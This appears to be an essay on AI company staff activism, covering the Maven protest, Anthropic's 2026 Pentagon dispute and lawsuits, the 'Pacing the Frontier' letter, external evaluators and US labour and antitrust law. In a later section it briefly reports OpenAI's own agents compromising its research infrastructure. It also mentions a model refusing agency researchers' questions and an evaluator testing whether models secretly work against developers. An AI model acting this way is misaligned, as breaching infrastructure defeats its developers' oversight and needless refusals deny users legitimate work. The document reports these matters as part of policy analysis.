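Google's staff later won a clearer victory over a much smaller programme. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, and Google supplied some of the technology. In March 2018 a leak revealed Google's role. Several thousand employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

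Google's staff were in a strong position because the company depended on AI engineers whom its rivals wanted to hire. The contract was also worth only millions of dollars at first, although executives hoped it would lead to much larger ones. The staff's demand was specific, so everyone could see whether the company had met it.

Google's employees kept their own work out of Maven for a time, but other contractors took over, most prominently the data company Palantir. By March 2026 the Pentagon was demonstrating a version that could manage every step from choosing a target to attacking it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. The newsletter cites an estimate that Maven let 20 people do targeting work that had once required 2,000. It also reports that the system used an AI model made by Anthropic.

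Google removed the weapons pledge from its published principles in February 2025. Google had made the pledge on its own, so it needed nobody's consent to withdraw it once keeping it no longer suited the company.

By then the staff had lost much of the leverage that had won the pledge. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed current and former employees about the change. One was Laura Nolan, who shares the journalist's surname and had resigned over Maven. She said Google had learned from the revolt to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and an internal social network. Layoffs across the industry had made people more cautious, and technology workers had never been good at organising because their employers had usually treated them well. Google had also dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-in protests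 over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

General-purpose models can also make military work harder to refuse. In 2018 Google needed engineers to work on Maven, and they could refuse the assignment. A company can now sell the same model to hospitals and armies, so a researcher may contribute to military work just by improving it. To avoid this, she might have to stop working on the model altogether.

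### What engineers say they would refuse

Few AI professionals seem to object to all military work. In 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of 160 people in the American AI industry. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing if the purpose was humanitarian. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. A majority strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but few strongly opposed work on military logistics.

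For *It's about Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 to study what software engineers do once they have an ethical concern. The participants' concerns included military uses, privacy and surveillance. Even participants in relatively powerful jobs often could not resolve their concerns. Some could not risk their income or their right to stay in a country, and their employers' incentives often worked against them. The study cannot show how common refusal is because the participants were not a random sample of engineers. It suggests why people who object to a project may still work on it.

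All three surveys predate the 2026 dispute, when the consequences of refusing the Pentagon became much more serious. An engineer who told a researcher in 2019 that she opposed autonomous weapons risked nothing.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026, Anthropic's leaders refused the military. Some of the company's researchers had complicated the negotiations, according to Curi, but the decision belonged to executives, who had the authority to turn down a contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

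American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see the military's requests to Claude or alter a model after delivering it.

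In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

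Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government and defence business. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs.

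The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic's product was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. Together they suggest that the Pentagon valued Claude but did not think it had to accept Anthropic's terms to get a good model. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

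### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of Google and OpenAI, two of the other vendors, tried to stop the Pentagon from turning to their companies. They signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to stand together and refuse the same two uses. The letter addressed the problem in the army example, where neither company wants to refuse alone. The signers accused the Pentagon of using that worry to divide the companies, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Reece (2026) copied the passage to his blog.

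The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google on the open letter at an early stage. More than 100 Google AI employees had also written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the open letter's total at more than 450 signers, almost 400 of them from Google. The total reached nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), and later almost a thousand.

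The letter showed staff at each company that people at the other agreed with them, but it could not bind either company's executives. The signers asked their leaders to refuse but did not say what they would do if the leaders accepted. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave over the dismissal of Sam Altman.

On 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close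 here."

A buyer with other suppliers could have bought from one of them, but punishing the first company to refuse can discourage the rest from refusing. The government's lawyer gave a different reason at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She said the main issue was trust, and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who did not trust the company could just stop buying from it.

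### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own contract with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI told the government it opposed the designation. OpenAI listed three "red lines" for its work with the military: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions.

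OpenAI relied more on technical controls than Anthropic had. It would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems on them, and keep some of its staff involved. It argued that these controls protected better than a usage policy because the company could check for itself whether anyone violated its limits. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude.

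The wording of the contract was weaker, though. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that the limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law or policy required human control. The Pentagon writes much of that policy and could change it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the contract as permitting autonomous "kill chains", while OpenAI was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons. Both can be partly right, because the contract may permit a use that the cloud arrangement makes impractical for now.

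OpenAI went ahead with its Pentagon contract but changed the terms after criticism from employees and customers, some of whom boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI then prohibited domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the models, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. The protest probably caused the new terms, since they addressed the critics' specific complaints within days, but it is hard to separate the employees' influence from the customers'.

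Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. It was unusual for employees to take a competitor's side.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, with a provisional ruling in March and a final one in August. In Washington, a federal appeals panel refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it in September by two votes to one.

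| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad intent required | Yes | No |
| Reason for the designation | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

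The judges interpreted much of the same evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court's majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on a report that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation.

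The majority thought that fixing the refusals would not remove the risk. It held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit what the military could do with it, even if the company could not change the model after delivery. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

The September ruling gives companies that refuse military terms less protection than Lin's did. Lin held that the Pentagon may choose any supplier but cannot use sweeping penalties to punish a critic. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing a term it considers essential to national security. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, raises the question of whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection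 might now count as a supply-chain risk too.

Neither decision has settled the matter. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under the first law, but under the second, the Pentagon can require its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from work they do for it. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before.

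Anthropic lost less than it had feared. It told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet in April officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and by November investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. A smaller firm that depended on defence contractors might not have survived the same treatment.

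### Google signs

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached about a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military and went ahead with the deal.

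According to lawyers and critics, Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had. The agreement states that Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that Google must also remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use the government wants. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful".

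The Maven protest had several times as many signers, but that was not the only reason for the different result. In 2018 Google could drop one small contract and lose little. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would have denied the military very little. Google could also point to Anthropic when it told employees that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

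By then, some employees were asking for less than cancellation. The researcher hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more openness about the contract. Google could grant that more easily, and it would still be useful even if another supplier had a contract.

### Who should decide on military use

Many people object to these refusals even when they dislike the uses in question. They argue that voters in a democracy choose the government that commands the armed forces and can replace it, but cannot vote out Amodei or a group of engineers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) makes a more measured argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that the supplier of a critical system should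 keep control over lawful military uses.

This objection should worry people who sympathise with Anthropic. Another company might forbid a government to use its model to defend an ally, or to enforce a law that the company's founders dislike. If suppliers' terms determine what an army can do, the army's powers depend partly on which company builds the best model. Amodei accepted part of the objection, saying that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

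One reply to the democratic objection appeals to conscience. An engineer who refuses to help build a weapon does not stop the government from building it, and a free country does not normally make people work on projects they think are wrong. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians who supported Anthropic in court argued that its position conformed with Catholic teaching. The appeal to conscience is strongest for individuals, and when the government can hire someone else. If the only company that can build a system refuses, or every capable engineer does, the refusal determines what the military can do. The democratic objection therefore becomes more serious as experts gain leverage.

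A second reply is that the elected government includes Congress as well as the Pentagon, and Congress has not clearly decided how the military may use AI. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. Contractual limits can temporarily fill such a gap in the law, and Congress can still pass a law of its own. Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that legislators should fill the gap, and that a company that dislikes the result should lobby them.

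But someone can accept that answer and still object to punishing a refusal. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep a promise of safety if the Pentagon could respond to any safeguard it disliked with a supply-chain designation (brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

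The third reply is about reliability, which experts usually understand better than voters and generals do. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals came from an understanding of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. Parnas had made the same kind of argument about SDI's software. A government can choose to accept the risk that a weapon will pick the wrong target, but it should first hear how often that is likely to happen.

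The reliability argument supports only part of what Anthropic asked for. It fits the limit on autonomous weapons well, but models may become more reliable, which would remove the justification for that limit. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because many people would worry more about a system that tracked Americans without mistakes. The military also tests Claude before using it, and commanders have long had to decide when an imperfect weapon is good enough. A company that refuses over reliability could state which test results would change its mind and let military testers try to produce them.

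## Open letters, staff coalitions and unions across AI companies

If only one company refuses work, a rival may take it on, so staff who want to change what the whole industry does have to act at several companies at once. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees across AI companies signed a letter that asked nothing of their employers. It was probably the largest joint action by AI company staff up to then.

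### The risk of signing first

If a letter makes AI development safer, everybody benefits, including colleagues who did not sign, but only the signers risk annoying their managers. Each signer's risk shrinks as the list grows. If a company held back the promotions of five signers picked at random, each signer's chance of being picked would be 50% on a list of ten, 5% on a list of a hundred and 0.5% on a list of a thousand. A letter with a thousand names is fairly safe to sign, but it can only get that many if some people sign while the list is short and the risk is higher.

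The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to an open letter. Suppose 100 employees can all see who has signed. One will sign alone, one will sign after one other person has, one after two others, and so on up to the last, who will sign only after the other 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the employee who needed one earlier signature needs two instead, the letter stops at one signature, even though opinion in the company is almost the same as in the first case.

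Organisers can get around this by collecting names privately and publishing them together once there are enough. In the example, all 100 employees would agree to appear on a list of 100, so the letter would get 100 signatures instead of one.

Anonymous signing also reduces the risk. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent staff from criticising them over risks. Six withheld their names, according to The Hill. But readers can't check how senior an anonymous signer is, and a signature that carries no risk is weaker evidence of conviction.

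A narrow request attracts people who disagree about everything else. It also commits them, and whoever receives it, to less.

### The rival that does not slow down

Companies have a similar problem with one another, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes using the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. The table uses made-up values to show one company's results against a single rival.

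| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

Staff could change this if they would strike against an employer that raced while its rival slowed down. Suppose such a strike would reduce the company's payoff by 1.5. Racing while the rival slowed would then yield 2.5, less than the 3 from slowing down together. Each company would do best by matching its rival, whether that meant slowing or racing, so each would need to be confident about what the other will do. A third company whose staff would not strike could spoil the arrangement for both.

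### Pacing the Frontier

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It said that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

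The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, had talked to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi credits the wording for much of the letter's support. The letter used the word "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown" and did not specify how bad the worst outcome might be, so people could sign without agreeing on either issue. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed although he did not know what form the tools should take.

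Employees circulated the letter privately before it came out on 28 July. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google, 62 for Meta and 18 elsewhere, including at Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines. About a quarter of the signers, 267 people, withheld their names. The total soon reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

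thezvi's post also quotes an estimate of the share of each workforce that had signed by that evening.

| Employer | Share who had signed | Employees, from LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's headcount for Anthropic is higher than the 5,300 employees the company had two months later, so the share of its employees who signed was probably a little above 10%. Some of the Google signers worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. The signers also included recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so the shares don't measure support among technical staff alone. By comparison, about 95% of OpenAI's employees signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return.

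Executives were among the signatories, so it is hard to treat the letter as pressure from employees on management. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the effort (Reuters, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

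Critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories had already asked for an international effort, which partly addresses his objection, but they did not explain how to get China to join.

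The letter showed very little bargaining power, because the signers did not threaten to withhold anything. It was more useful for letting people know what others thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". Common knowledge means that people know something and know that everyone else knows it. An OpenAI researcher who privately wanted a slowdown could now see that hundreds of people at Anthropic took the problem seriously, and so could the executives of both companies.

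### How much the letter changed

The Hugging Face attack is a strong alternative explanation for what the companies did next. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down the service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training resumed under tighter security, but one kind of training for the latest models it planned to release stayed paused for two weeks. The letter cannot have caused the shutdown, which came eight days earlier.

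OpenAI added further restrictions in August after tests suggested that its Astra model might have advanced hacking skills. The next week, it gave models of that class about 59% less computing power and other models about 17% more, which offset most of the reduction. If staff win a pause on one model, the company may therefore move the hardware to another.

Employees pressed harder in September. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites six people as saying that workers urged top executives to pause development after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay that called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House,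 promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The attack explains these pledges better than the letter, which did not mention evaluators. Apollo Research, a group that tests models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders usually examined a model only shortly before its release, while the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have had a chance to notice it.

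The letter and the private lobbying in September probably made the pledges easier to give. Executives could see that promising openness would please many of the people they most wanted to keep, and that staff at rival companies were asking for similar things. But the White House accord didn't provide the international tools for pacing that the letter had requested. An outside evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but can't make several companies slow down together or assure one company that the others have slowed down.

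### What the evaluators got

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the non-profit METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined pieces of information, and METR can publicly question those cuts. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so METR seems to have got better terms than the companies first wanted to give.

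OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
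| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | A broader assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four groups at OpenAI has the job of checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, and none has access to its internal message channels. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The company described this as a first phase, so it may widen the access later.

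Anthropic came much closer to doing what it had promised, but it still chooses its own evaluators. METR cannot see the basic design, or architecture, of Anthropic's models either, and one of the sharpest safety disputes of autumn 2026 was about architecture.

### From letters to organisations

Staff can request evaluators in an open letter, but an organisation with members inside the company could also check six weeks later whether they had arrived. Former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September. It started as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and also aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". By September, some employees were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, The Irish Times reported. The coalition has not published enough about its membership for outsiders to judge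 its strength.

Google's employees have tried more conventional unions. A few hundred of them launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021 with the Communications Workers of America. It accepts contractors as well as employees and has no legal right to negotiate for the whole workforce. In 2023, one group of its members won bargaining rights when contractors in Texas who worked on YouTube Music for the outsourcing firm Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to unionise. They lost their jobs the following February when the contract ended, and one learned of it while asking the Austin city council for support.

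At Google DeepMind in London, about 300 employees were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union by April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported. DeepMind had about 2,000 staff in Britain. The employees objected to Google's work for the Israeli government and to its removal of a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. British law protects people from dismissal for joining a union, and a union with enough support can force an employer to recognise it. But compulsory recognition gives the union a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the employer can refuse to discuss military contracts.

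Belfield's 2020 analysis of AI activism explained the staff's successes up to that point partly by their scarcity and partly by their being an epistemic community, in Peter Haas's sense. He thought this community could split as it grew. The 2026 letter suggests that a shared culture had survived across rival companies, at least for a modest request. The disputes over military contracts suggest much less agreement about what to do.

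Researchers often count these protests using Collective Action in Tech, a public archive of strikes, petitions and other actions by technology workers. It relies on what people have made public, so it misses private conversations that changed a manager's mind, and probably many petitions that failed early. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, who have worked on the archive, studied a decade of protests over AI in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). They found that some workers justified having a say because they were themselves subject to the technology, some because they claimed control over what their labour produced, and some because they knew the system better than their managers did. Frontier researchers mostly use the last argument, which is a reason to listen to them but no particular reason to let them make the decisions.

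### Scott Alexander's case for a union

In a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander urged AI researchers to organise. He thought a few employees could call themselves a research council and rely on the basic rights that American law gives to any workers who act together, without needing an official union with an election and a contract.

His main example is the "looped transformer", a model design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more of its reasoning internally, where people cannot read it. Suppose OpenAI orders its researchers to build one because Anthropic might do so first. OpenAI's staff could ask organised staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company built it. If they would, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. The earlier table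 shows how this strike changes the payoffs. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design, but thinks a deal between two unions might give a government a starting point.

He also suggests that a union could demand evaluators by a fixed date, or figures on how much computing power goes to safety. A union might even help well-meaning executives by making their promises more believable. Outsiders have little reason to trust a promise that nobody inside the company can enforce, but they have more reason to trust it if staff would protest a breach. This is a sensible partial answer to the commitment problem, although it lasts only as long as the company needs those staff.

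Alexander argues that scarcity matters more than legal protection. He writes that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required. But the hypothetical company with 100 equally valuable researchers would lose 6.2 if twelve left and 10 if it agreed to outside testing, so their threat would not be enough to win the testing. He is right only if those twelve are worth much more than average, or if the company would lose little by conceding.

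### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a company had broken the law by firing seven workers who walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore, even though they had no union and had made no formal demand. Alexander is therefore right that a small, informal group can have legal rights.

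A group's activity is protected only if its purpose concerns the workers' interests as employees, which is narrower than Alexander's description of protected activity as almost anything that looks like labour activism. Safety staffing, protection for whistleblowers and the automation of researchers' own jobs could all qualify. A demand to avoid a design because it might endanger the public is much less likely to qualify. Alexander accepts this, but replies that staff could strike anyway because the company would not dare to dismiss them.

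Two other limits on the Act's protection could surprise researchers. The courts and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, have generally declined to protect employees who stay at work and draw their pay while refusing part of the job. A researcher who refuses to work on the looped design but does the rest of their job may have less protection than one who walks out. Employees can also lose protection by criticising their company in public. In a 1953 case, the Supreme Court let a North Carolina television station dismiss technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. Employees who tell the public that their company's model is dangerous would be wise to explain how the danger relates to their own work.

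The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, and in 1980 it applied this to professors at Yeshiva University because they effectively decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. Ordinary professional work does not make someone a manager, but an AI researcher who leads a team or helps decide which models to build may fall outside the Act. The staff who are hardest to replace are often in this position, and a company could weaken its experts' legal protection by giving them a real say in policy.

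The right to strike gives workers only limited protection. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been able to permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. They must still offer the strikers suitable jobs as these become vacant, unless the strikers have found equivalent work elsewhere. Alexander mentions permanent replacement in a footnote, but is not strictly correct that the company can then fire the strikers. Employers cannot permanently replace people who strike over the employer's breach of labour law.

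The penalties are light for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. An employer that illegally dismisses someone usually has to offer to rehire her and make up her losses, often years later, but the Act provides for no fine. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country long before then. Winning an official union election would also give staff little say over models, because the company would have to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and conditions but could generally refuse to bargain over which products to build.

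### When unions and employers combine

Two people told The Irish Times that AI companies worry that agreeing among themselves to slow down would get them into antitrust trouble. Alexander hopes that staff could make the deal instead, because unions get more freedom. Congress did exempt ordinary union activity from antitrust law in 1914, and it strengthened the exemption in 1932. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that the exemption covers a union acting in its own interest, as long as the union does not combine with groups outside the labour movement.

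In *Allen Bradley v. IBEW* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that a New York electricians' union had lost its antitrust exemption by helping businesses create a monopoly. Local contractors had agreed with the union to buy equipment only from manufacturers that employed its members, and the manufacturers had agreed to sell in the city only to contractors that did the same. These agreements grew into a scheme in which all three groups shut out equipment from elsewhere and controlled prices. The union's members gained jobs and higher wages, and some manufacturers charged far more in New York than they did for identical goods outside it. The Court said the union might lawfully have done many of the same things alone.

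In Alexander's example, the antitrust risk depends heavily on what the executives do. If Anthropic's researchers decide on their own to strike over a design that threatens their jobs, they have a reasonable claim to the exemption. If Altman suggests that his staff call their friends at Anthropic, and Amodei welcomes the calls, the unions begin to look like a way for two competitors to coordinate. Alexander recognises that a "nod-and-wink deal" might be illegal but expects any punishment to be weak. However, companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, and executives may not want to take that risk.

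The subject of the deal also matters. In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a union and Chicago grocers to agree not to sell fresh meat in the evening, because opening hours were so closely tied to the butchers' own working hours. A deal to limit the automation of research might resemble this case if researchers would lose their jobs without it. A deal against a dangerous design would be less closely tied to working conditions, and good motives would not necessarily make it legal. In 1978 the Court rejected an argument by a society of professional engineers that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that people who think competition harms the public in their industry should take the argument to Congress.

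*Pacing the Frontier* was roughly a petition to Washington. Since the early 1960s the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not apply to people who sincerely petition the government, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. Whether or not the organisers had this in mind, they chose the one form of joint action that executives and staff of rival companies could take with little legal danger.

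### The controllers who were hard to replace

The 1981 strike by American air traffic controllers severely tested Alexander's claim that scarce workers hardly need the law. The controllers worked for the federal government, which could not train replacements quickly. Their union, PATCO, wanted higher pay and a shorter work week. Its negotiators accepted a deal in June, but the members overwhelmingly rejected it in July, and about 13,000 of them went on strike on 3 August. President Reagan said their demands would cost $681 million, 17 times as much as the June deal.

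Federal employees could not legally strike. Reagan gave the air traffic controllers 48 hours to return, and when most stayed out he dismissed more than 11,000 of them, roughly two-thirds of the country's controllers, and banned them from being rehired. By October the union had lost its right to represent the controllers.

Planes kept flying because the government had prepared for months and was willing to accept fewer flights. About 3,000 supervisors worked alongside about 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike, and the armed forces lent several hundred more. Officials ordered airlines to cut their schedules at the busiest airports. About half of flights ran at first, and most were running again within weeks.

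After the government won, rebuilding a fully trained workforce took most of a decade, and estimates of the total cost, including the airlines' losses, run into billions of dollars. On those figures alone, the government would have done better to pay the $681 million. But Reagan was also bargaining with every other federal union, and he gained a reputation for meaning what he said. The executives of an AI company might accept a similar loss if they expected one concession on safety to lead to many more.

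The law mattered in 1981 even though air traffic controllers were scarce. Because their strike was illegal, Reagan could fire them at once and present himself as defending the law, and polls suggested that most Americans supported him. If the controllers had had the rights of private employees, he could have hired replacements but not fired them just for striking. AI researchers who strike over something the Act does not cover would be closer to the controllers' position than Alexander suggests.

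AI researchers have much better outside options than the air traffic controllers did, though. A dismissed researcher can often join a rival company, while almost nobody in the country except the government employed civilian controllers. The government also had no competitor, so it could cut flights in half without losing passengers to another air traffic system. An AI company can keep selling its existing models during a strike, but if it halves its research, it will fall behind companies that do not.

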